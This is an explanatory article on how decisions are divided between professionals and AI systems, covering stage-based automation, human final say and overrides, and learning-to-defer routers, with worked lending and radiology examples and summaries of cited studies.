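# Dividing decisions between humans and AI in high-stakes professions

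## What it means to share a decision with a machine

Doctors, lawyers, lenders and pilots increasingly share their decisions with automated systems. The system may be a fixed formula, an autopilot or a model trained on past cases. A *division* is an arrangement that assigns some of the steps or cases in a decision process to the system and the rest to a person. The *client* is the person the professional decides for or about, such as a patient, a borrower, an investor, a party to a dispute or a passenger.

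A loan application shows the parts of such a process. A baker asks a bank for money to open a second shop. Someone or something has to gather the facts, such as her accounts, her tax returns and her record of repaying earlier debts, and then predict how likely she is to fall behind on payments. The bank weighs the chance of a loss against the interest it would earn and perhaps against the value of keeping a long-standing customer. It then decides whether to approve the loan, refuse it or offer a smaller sum, and acts by paying out the money or sending a letter. Finally, somebody answers for the result if the loan goes bad or the baker complains that a refusal was unfair.

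*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), divides a visit to the doctor in much the same way. X-rays and blood tests supply the data, and the diagnosis predicts what would follow from treatment A or treatment B. Judgment means weighing those prospects for a patient of this age, with this family and these feelings about side effects. The treatment and its outcome follow. The scheme does not treat deciding, or answering for the decision, as separate steps. A bank needs both steps because three different people may weigh an application, sign it and face the complaint.

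A machine can take any of these steps without taking the others. Software may collect the baker's bank records and leave everything else to a loan officer, or it may calculate the risk of default from facts the officer typed in. The bank can automate the weighing by setting a cut-off score that reflects its appetite for risk, and still have an officer decide each case. It can also let the system approve small loans while staff release the money. Answering for the result is the exception. Software can log the reasons for a refusal and draft the reply to a complaint, but the bank or someone who works there still faces the lawsuit or the lost job.

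Predicting and weighing are harder to separate than the list suggests. Agrawal and colleagues expected human judgment to become more valuable as machine prediction got cheaper, because people use the two together, but they granted that some judgment would itself become a series of predictions. In their example of driving, engineers stopped writing a rule for every situation on the road and trained systems to predict what a human driver would do. One reader objected, in a comment beneath the essay, that predicting what a person would do replaces judgment, whereas a prediction about the world still requires it. In lending, a model that estimates the baker's risk of default leaves someone to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A model trained to reproduce past loan officers' approvals already incorporates their decisions about which risks to accept, although both models' outputs appear as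 a number on the same screen.

*Discretion* is the freedom to weigh the particulars of a case when no rule determines the answer. Suppose the baker's file shows a lawsuit, and she explains that a supplier sued her over flour that never arrived. Her explanation is *soft information*, meaning relevant facts that are hard to put into data, and an officer with discretion may give it weight. *Decision authority* is the power to settle an outcome rather than advise on it. Someone can have one without much of the other. An officer who must approve every applicant above the cut-off has decision authority but almost no discretion, while a senior analyst may be free to weigh every detail of a file but only advise on the outcome.

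### Accuracy, authority and answerability

People discussing shared decisions often confuse three questions: who is more accurate, who has the right to decide and who is answerable. Accuracy can be measured by comparing predictions with what happened, for a particular kind of case and a particular version of the system. The right to decide comes from a law, a licence, a contract or the client's consent, so a statistician who can predict the outcome of an operation better than the patient can does not gain the right to order it. Being answerable means having to explain the decision, pay for the damage or face discipline. A hospital or bank can be answerable even if its managers never saw the case.

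Greater accuracy may be a good reason for an organisation to give a machine authority over a decision, but it is not always a sufficient one, even if the organisation cares only about results. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who can give authority either to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the employee has to put effort into learning what the options are worth, and the principal has to motivate that effort. In the model, a principal who wants the effort is more likely to give the employee the authority, spends less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI. This result about incentives is theoretical and does not show how often real firms face the trade-off.

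### By stage, by case and by the client's choice

A division *by stage* splits the work inside a single case. For example, software marks suspicious areas on a screening X-ray, and a radiologist looks at the image and the marks and decides whether to call the patient back. When a person can accept, change or reject the machine's recommendation, that person has the *final say*. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*. Engineers distinguish many such arrangements, called levels of automation, by how much the machine does at each stage.

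A division *by case* gives some cases to the machine and the rest to a person. The bank's system might decide every small loan for applicants with clean records and pass the remaining files to an officer. Passing a case from the machine to a person under a rule set in advance is called *deferral*. Nobody reviews the cases the system keeps, so it matters a good deal which ones it passes on.

A person can also do the sorting, deciding which cases to hand to the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement mathematically. In the paper, a delegate is an AI agent that, unlike an adviser, acts without anyone reviewing its choice. One example is a flight-booking agent that travellers use for personal trips but never for business trips, where the right booking depends on company guidelines and an itinerary that the agent does not have.

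Some invented figures illustrate what follows from this. Suppose the agent must set a price limit for each ticket, and business and personal trips are equally common. The right limit for a business trip is always $600. For a personal trip it is $100 when fares are low and $300 when they are high, which are equally likely. The traveller knows which kind of trip she is planning but not whether fares are low or high, and the agent knows the reverse. An agent tuned to minimise squared error on its own, the measure Greenwood and colleagues use, would set the average limits: $350 when fares are low and $450 when they are high. These are so far off for both kinds of trip that the traveller does better by herself, setting $600 for business trips and $200 for personal ones, so she never uses the agent. An agent tuned only for personal trips would set $100 when fares are low and $300 when they are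 high. Its limits would be far too low for business trips, but she would handle those herself and give it only the personal trips, for which its limits are exactly right.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best stand-alone agent and the best delegate can be arbitrarily large. This reasoning applies to loan applications as well as to minor errands like booking a flight, where the traveller herself bears the consequences of a bad choice. A lending system's average accuracy over all applications is a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones it actually decides.

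A division *by the client's choice* lets the person whose case it is decide what role the AI plays. A clinic might let each patient choose whether software alone or a radiologist reads their scan, so two patients with identical scans could get different arrangements. A patient may choose for reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting someone they can question.

Real arrangements mix these forms. A bank may defer a difficult application to an officer, show that officer the system's score, and let the applicant ask for a review by someone else. Calling all of this "human oversight" obscures which of these steps happen for a given applicant.

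### The Fitts list and the objection to it

The study of how to divide decisions between people and machines began in air traffic control. Fitts led ten psychologists in planning research for the American body that was developing the future control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), considered four possible roles for people: no operating role, monitoring an automatic system, performing only the critical functions, or full control aided by better displays and computers. To choose among these roles, the psychologists wanted a general account of what people and machines each do better, so they drew up a list of eleven statements.

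| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
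| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than a literal reading of their list, which would give each function to whichever side performs it better. They compared people with "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. They also doubted that people could monitor complex automatic equipment and take control when it failed. They suggested the reverse, in which equipment would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This also divides the decision, since the person makes it and the machine has a narrow veto.

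The best-known objection came half a century later, in Dekker and Woods's *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), which takes its title from a nickname for such lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that listing who does what cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They blamed the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", and wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along.

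A new machine can create tasks that no comparison of human and machine abilities would have listed, because they did not exist until the machine arrived. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recount an earlier study of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to prepare the display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and then opened it. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen.

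De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that theories of human-machine teamwork don't tell a designer explicitly whether to automate a given function, whereas the list does. The list also describes fairly well what industries went on to do, which was to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people. They add that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism, including the concern that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. By 1962, however, Fitts himself was calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

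The list has held up better than its critics allow as a description of where automation tends to go first, but it has two weaknesses as a method for dividing professional work. First, its entries go out of date. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already point to machines that recognised faces and drew general rules from data, both of which the list assigns to humans. Second, it compares the abilities of humans and machines before the work is divided, and the division can change what people are able to do. A loan officer may have learned to read hard applications by spending years on easy ones. If a machine takes the easy ones, the person who receives the hard ones in ten years' time will not have the abilities that justified giving them to a human.

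### What makes a division stable

In a *stable division*, each side keeps its authority over years, in practice as well as on paper. Practice can diverge from a written rule because the rule stays the same until someone rewrites it, while practice can change a little with every case. Hollnagel and Dekker call the two "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done", and hold that some gap between them is unavoidable.

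The bank's policy might give an officer the final say over the system's recommendations. In her first month, she reads every file and overrides a few recommendations. But the recommendations are usually sound, and her manager counts how many files she closes each day. Three years later, she usually signs the recommendation without reading the file. The policy hasn't changed, but her approval has become *nominal review*, a review that the rules still require but in which she seldom examines the case or changes the outcome. In practice, authority now lies with the system and whoever set its cut-off score.

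Much of this change comes from people losing skill and attention. A Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) article on Athey and her co-authors' model compares the risk to people falling "asleep at the wheel". Missing information can have the same effect on someone who is paying attention. Fitts and his colleagues observed that a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a while beforehand.

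Authority can also shift from the machine to the person. Officers who distrust the score may learn which figures to re-enter until an applicant passes, so that the machine shares in the decision only formally. This does not always harm the client. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to fill the gaps that designers left, and an officer who works around a bad score may be helping the baker. A stable division can also be a poor one if it consistently gives a task to the side that does it badly.

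An organisation's records may not show whether its staff are checking an AI system's recommendations or simply approving them. A bank officer who overrides one recommendation in a hundred may be reading every file and finding that the system is usually right, or she may be reading almost none. To find out, the bank would have to look at the recommendations that turned out to be wrong and count how many she caught.

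## Dividing one decision by stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard description of a division by stage. It separates the work into four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate the stages to different degrees.

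A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can bleed if his dose is too high or develop a clot if it is too low, so his clinic tests his blood every few weeks and adjusts the dose. Software might collect each result from the laboratory and predict how his clotting will change, while a doctor chooses the new dose and a nurse phones him with it. The clinic would then have automated the first two stages almost completely and left the last two to people.

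Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a tool for designers. A designer proposes a degree of automation for each stage and first asks how it would affect the performance of the people still involved. The designer then asks how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do. For the decision stage they used a scale of ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At the tenth, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

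The scheme is more reliable as a vocabulary than as a theory of behaviour. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions are often wrong in practice. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

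### The line between approving and delegating

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a scale specific to medicine, with five levels of clinical autonomy. The warfarin examples below are invented.

| Level | Name | What warfarin software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the patient's test results over time |
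| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the new prescription, which a doctor must confirm before it takes effect |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change the dose by itself within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the dose over months and adapt its approach as the patient responds |

A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for booking the next blood test and at A1 for the dose.

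At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares actions that are ready to run. The doctor releases an order the software has prepared instead of writing it herself, and Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the software can act without anyone approving the action in that case at that time. Under this definition, a dose that changes unless a doctor objects within an hour is already A3, because her silence does not count as authorisation.

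At A2 the doctor decides this patient's dose, whereas at A3 somebody has decided in advance which patients and which dose changes the software may handle. If a dose is wrong at A3, one question is whether those limits were sensible. A clinic can also move from A2 to A3 without noticing. If its doctors confirm every prepared order unread, it is operating at A3 in practice but may lack the limits and monitoring that A3 needs.

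Liu and Liu want hospitals to record what each system may do and under what conditions, link its authority to evidence from where it is used, and suspend or downgrade it when those conditions are no longer met. They think A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and do not treat a higher level as progress. The scale is still a proposal, and they leave independent evaluators to test whether different people would assign a system the same level.

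### How final say works

At A1 and A2 a person has the final say, which is by far the most common arrangement in research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray. The software may display a label such as "abnormal", a probability, a coloured patch over a suspicious area or a written explanation. She compares this output with what she sees in the X-ray, decides whether to look further, and then accepts or overrides it.

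If a radiologist records her own reading before she sees the software's output, she has to read every scan in full, but her reading is independent of the software's and the hospital has a record of what she would have decided alone. If she sees the output from the start, she can go straight to the marked area, which is faster. But the output may influence what she notices elsewhere, and the hospital can't tell which of her correct answers she would have reached without it.

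A doctor with final say over an AI's readings of scans can take as long to check a reading thoroughly as to read the scan herself. The hospital saves no time if she checks every reading that carefully, but her approval adds nothing to accuracy if she doesn't check at all. A hospital that expects her final say to make the work both faster and safer is relying on her to pick the right scans for a closer look and check the others lightly.

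### When overrides help

A person with the final say improves on the AI only if her overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort cases by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. They call it "corrective overriding" when a person rejects a wrong answer from the AI, and "detrimental overriding" when she rejects a right one.

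In a hypothetical example of how the condition works, two doctors, Amir and Blum, each classify 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal. Each doctor alone would get 800 right, and the software alone would get 850 right. When a doctor and the software agree, their shared answer stands.

| Doctor's own reading and software's output | Scans | Right in the end with Amir | Right in the end with Blum |
|---|---|---|---|
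| Both right | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Doctor wrong, software right | 150 | 120 | 75 |
| Doctor right, software wrong | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 835 |

Amir overrides the software 90 times. He corrects 60 errors and introduces 30, so he ends up with 30 fewer errors than the software alone. Blum corrects the same 60 errors but introduces 75, so she ends up with 15 more. She still does better with the software than without it, so a hospital that compared only her assisted and unassisted readings would call the arrangement a success.

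Giving a doctor the final say can stop helping when the software improves, even if the doctor loses no skill. Suppose the hospital buys better software, which reads 950 of the 1,000 scans correctly. Amir alone would still read 800 correctly, including 30 of the 50 that the software gets wrong. On another 180 scans, he is wrong and the software is right. If he keeps his old habits, he corrects 60% of the 30 errors he could catch and wrongly rejects 20% of the 180 correct answers he disagrees with. He therefore corrects 18 errors and introduces 36, for a final total of 932 correct readings. His patients get more accurate readings than they did with the old software, but 950 would be correct if he accepted every output.

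In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI is much better than the person, people correct it less, which can prevent the two together from beating the AI alone. They also found that the combination could outperform both the person and the AI, even when people were prone to automation bias, as long as the two tended to make different errors. The doctor has to recognise something about the particular case, because overall accuracy is not enough to decide when to overrule the AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl described this as the "broken leg" problem: a formula may predict well that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

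The count gives equal weight to all errors, but a hospital may not want to, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. Blum's overrides could therefore be worth keeping if most of the errors she introduced were false alarms and most of those she corrected were missed tumours.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare results measured on different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), which is Blum's pattern. The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most approvals and diagnoses.

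The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people used the same interface to judge fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds, and the AI scored 73% on both. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, although their review did not test this explanation.

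The results behind these averages vary widely, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students doing tasks that researchers had chosen. The benchmark is also demanding, because picking whichever side scored higher in an experiment tends to favour the side that was lucky in that sample. This would make the combination look somewhat worse than it is. Still, the contrast between strong and weak human performers is large, and it is what one would expect from the count of overrides.

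A successor to that review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, so the move to generative AI did not remove the problem. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some individual figures may be wrong.

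The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review linked them to larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 review also linked giving people and AI different sub-tasks to better results on both measures. Only three experiments in the earlier review had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In most final-say experiments, the AI makes a complete decision and the person then makes the same decision again, which is closer to duplicating the decision than dividing it. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways too.

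An earlier experiment with radiologists had pointed to a cause. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reported, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and the software both react to the same faint shadow, the software's agreement is weaker evidence than a second, independent sign would be. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases were best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of this failure to allow for overlap, or "correlation neglect", in which the amount of overlap and the AI's ability determine whether assistance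 improves or impairs a person's decisions.

Two members of the radiology team later tested such arrangements directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. For each statement, participants could see an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, follow a link to a web search and enter their own estimate.

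The method compares the accuracy of people who see the AI's probability with the accuracy of following the AI automatically. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% probability of being true, and statements with that score are true 95% of the time. Always answering "true" to these statements would be right 95% of the time. If people who see the score are right only 90% of the time, they get five fewer answers right in every hundred than automation would. In general, let *x* be the AI's probability and *V*(*x*) the share of correct answers from people who see it. Automation does better wherever *V*(*x*) is below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than automation, because she could always follow the AI.

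In the first stage, each participant judged 30 statements. The researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*, predicted the accuracy of five arrangements from it, and then tested the predictions in a second stage. Their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants and eight statements under each arrangement. In three arrangements, people decided every statement and saw either no AI estimate, the full estimate, or a simplified one with three possible values. In the other two, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, with or without its estimate.

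All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate, but hiding the estimate made no detectable difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. When people made every decision, seeing the AI's estimate did help, and the three-value version worked about as well as the full one.

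This largely supports the radiology result but revises the explanation. In the radiology experiment, the researchers attributed the neglect of AI advice to too little confidence in the AI. Here, Agarwal and colleagues found that people responded about correctly to the AI but were overconfident in their own information. Training hospital staff to trust the software more would therefore not address overconfidence. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, consistent with the model by Athey and her co-authors, but the effect on accuracy was small.

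The participants were not professionals, and someone checking an isolated fact has less private knowledge than a doctor who has examined the patient. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They did not run a new experiment, and the calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from the older one.

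### Giving the person a coarser signal

Even when a person must decide every case, an organisation can change what she sees. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real loan applications. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan the borrower repaid on time or refusing one the borrower did not.

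The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. One group saw only the application, and another also saw the AI's risk score as a probability. The other three saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% threshold worked best, as the theory predicted. Participants in that group were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability and 6 points more accurate than those who had no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the group with the full probability.

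People can make better decisions when an AI gives them less information. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying on time. If correct approvals and correct refusals are rewarded equally, approving is the better choice, but an officer who discounts the AI's predictions may see 55% as a weak case and refuse. If the AI reports only "above 50%", it groups this applicant with those who score 80% or 95%. The average chance of repaying in that group is high enough that the officer approves, though she still has the formal power to refuse.

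Men benefited nearly four times as much from AI help as women did, although both did about equally well without it. Less experienced staff also improved more than experienced staff. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points on average, but the estimate comes from a statistical model of past decisions.

The remedy assumes that the application tells specialists nothing useful about repayment that the AI's score does not already reflect. That was true in this experiment, so the specialists could only lose accuracy by departing from the AI, and full automation would have done better still. The assumption may fail in practice, as with the baker whose supplier sued her. Her explanation might reasonably tip a decision when the score is 52% and should probably not when it is 5%, but an officer who sees only "above" or "below" cannot tell a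 borderline score from an extreme one. The threshold also depends on the stakes. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would need one well above 50%.

### Deciding when to check

A clearer signal does not help if the person has no reason to examine it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI, and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

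In their main example the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. If she delegates and catches a share *c* of the AI's errors, the success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × *c* × 0.75.

The last term is the share of tasks on which the AI fails, she notices and her second attempt succeeds. She has to catch about 38% of the errors to match her success rate when working alone. If she caught all of them, the success rate would rise to about 91%.

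Whether she checks depends on what she gains from it. Suppose that she gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, that doing a task by hand takes 4 units of effort and delegating takes none, and that she is so poor at finding errors that checking is never worth her time. Working by hand is then worth 0.5 units to her on average, while delegating without checking is worth 3.1. Her employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of her effort, so her manual work is worth 6.3 units to the employer and her unchecked delegation only 4.9. She delegates, which is sensible for her, and the success rate for clients falls from 75% to 65%.

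The change can also be sudden. In the model, the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. With the same figures, she does every task by hand as long as her effort cost is below 1.4 units, and delegates every task once it is slightly higher. A small increase in workload could therefore end her careful work entirely. A worker who is good at finding errors may instead switch from manual work to delegating and checking the results, and serve clients better than before.

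This suggests that an employer should make checking easier and more rewarding, for example by showing the evidence behind an output or training staff to find the AI's typical mistakes. But Huang and colleagues show that improving the AI, or even workers' ability to check it, can lead some workers to delegate when their employer would prefer them not to.

In their main model, the worker is rational and knows how reliable the AI is. Each task is separate, so her skills do not change with practice or disuse. Checking never leads her to reject a correct answer, so more checking can only raise her success rate. But Blum introduced more errors than she corrected, so she might do worse the more often she looked for reasons to disagree.

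## Dividing the caseload

Dividing cases between a person and an AI relieves the person of most of them, whereas having the final say requires her to handle every one. In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, nearly all of the benefit came from this kind of division. How well it works depends largely on the *router*, the software that sorts the cases.

### The deferral rule

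A router should send a case to a person when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time.

The expected loss from a decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a lending model has a 10% chance of deciding an application wrongly, a loan officer has a 4% chance, and a mistake would cost the bank $5,000. The expected loss is $500 with the model and $200 with the officer, so the bank should send the application to the officer if her time to review it costs less than $300.

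If all mistakes do equal harm and the person's time is free, the system only needs to compare the person's chance of being right with the chance that the machine's best answer is right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers to the person whenever the person's chance is at least as high.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays and simulates two ways of combining their readings. Raising an alert when either saw a problem caught 90.0% of the abnormalities but correctly cleared only 90.0% of the normal readings, compared with 97.0% for the AI alone. Requiring both to see the problem correctly cleared 99.5% of the normal readings but caught only 45.0% of the abnormalities.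 Mistakes in medicine rarely do equal harm, and a hospital more worried about missed abnormalities than false alarms would prefer the first rule.

The simplest routers use only the machine's confidence. In *rejection learning*, the machine answers when it is confident enough and hands every other case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that this is equivalent to also taking the person's expected loss into account if that loss is the same on every case, which it seldom is. Its example is a melanoma detector that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on those tumours, patients are better off with the machine's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows some other illness especially well, the machine should hand over those cases even when it is fairly confident.

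### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to read, 9,000 routine and 1,000 unusual. The machine misreads 1% of the routine scans and 20% of the unusual ones. Radiologists misread 2% of the routine scans and 8% of the unusual ones.

| Who reads the scans | Errors on routine scans | Errors on unusual scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 200 | 290 |
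| Radiologists alone | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Perfect split | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Router finds 600 of the unusual scans | 90 | 128 | 218 |

With a perfect split, the hospital makes 90 fewer errors than its radiologists would make alone, and the radiologists read a tenth of the scans. The router in the last row sends no routine scans to radiologists by mistake, but it leaves 400 unusual scans with the machine. The machine gets 80 of these wrong, while radiologists would have got 32 wrong, which accounts for the 48 extra errors.

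Each unusual scan that the router finds prevents 0.12 errors on average, so it has to find only 250 of them to match the radiologists' total of 260 errors. The radiologists would then read 250 scans instead of 10,000. Sending a routine scan to a radiologist by mistake adds only 0.01 errors and takes some of the radiologist's time. If the radiologists have time to spare, the router should send too many scans rather than too few, because finding another 100 unusual scans would make up for sending 1,000 routine ones by mistake.

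The same figures show the danger of relying on the machine's confidence to divide the scans. If radiologists erred on 25% of the unusual scans instead of 8%, the machine's confidence would not change, so a router based on it would still send the same 600 scans to radiologists. The total would rise to 320 errors, 30 more than the machine would make alone.

### Training the router

The router has to estimate from each scan how well the machine and the person are likely to do, because scans don't arrive labelled "routine" or "unusual". Madras and colleagues called their method for this *learning to defer*. The model trains on past cases, each with the correct answer and the person's decision. For each case, it produces an answer and a probability of passing the case to the person. Training penalises the model's error in proportion to the probability of keeping the case, and the person's error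 in proportion to the probability of passing it on. The designer can also add a fixed penalty for each deferral.

Real decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision-maker. One was accurate and had information that the model lacked, another was strongly biased, and the third was inconsistent. They found that learning to defer could make the combined system more accurate or fairer with each of them.

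Mozannar and Sontag simplified the training by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A system that looks for pneumonia would have three outputs: pneumonia, no pneumonia and defer. For each training case, the loss to be minimised is

−log *p*(correct answer) − *r* × log *p*(defer),

where *p* is the share of the total score that the model gives to an output, and *r* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. Every case therefore pushes up the score of the correct answer, and a case that the person got right also pushes up the score of "defer".

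Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores reproduce the deferral rule. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia and a radiologist would be right about it 90% of the time. The scores for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" approach the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or about 37%, 16% and 47% of the total. "Defer" has the highest score, so the X-ray goes to the radiologist.

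A designer could instead train the machine first, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can waste a simple model's limited capacity. In a version of their example, a model can only separate sick patients from healthy ones with a straight line. A doctor diagnoses the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, and a straight line would work well for the smaller group. A model trained on everyone fits neither group, while one trained together with its router can leave the larger group to the doctor and fit the smaller one. But the second model cannot take over if the doctor leaves, because it was not fitted to the larger group.

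Training only the router avoids this dependence, and it is often the only choice for a hospital that has bought a model it may not alter. Researchers call this "two-stage" training, to distinguish it from "single-stage" training, which trains the model and router together.

### Several experts and limited time

If several experts are available, the router can add each one's expected loss to the cost of their time and choose the lowest total. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, describe how researchers extended both kinds of training from one expert to several. They also point out that, in many of the earlier methods, minimising the training loss may not find a machine and a router that would make no errors together, even if the designer's chosen family of models contains such a pair.

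Staff time limits how many cases a router can send to people. If the radiologists in the example can read only 300 scans, the router should choose the 300 on which they would reduce the expected loss most, which would leave the hospital with 254 errors. This has the same effect as raising the price of the radiologists' time until only 300 scans are worth sending. The same scan might therefore go to a radiologist on a quiet day but stay with the machine on a busy one.

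*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties during training to keep the share of cases sent to people between an upper and a lower limit set by the designer. When the router sends people too many cases, training increases the penalty for deferring. When it sends too few, training increases the penalty for keeping cases. A clinic could include a patient's wish for a human reader as another term in the same calculation.

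### A test on chest X-rays

Most tests of learning to defer use simulated people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, preprint, September 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays from a public dataset called Collab-CXR. For each of 14 possible findings on an X-ray, the router could accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The researchers could add the third option because the radiologists had made some readings with an AI's help and others without it. This option is useful if the AI's output helps radiologists with some findings and misleads them on others, as it did in this dataset.

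The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Collab-CXR and on two larger datasets, with the best router of each type.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | Router with two options | Router with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
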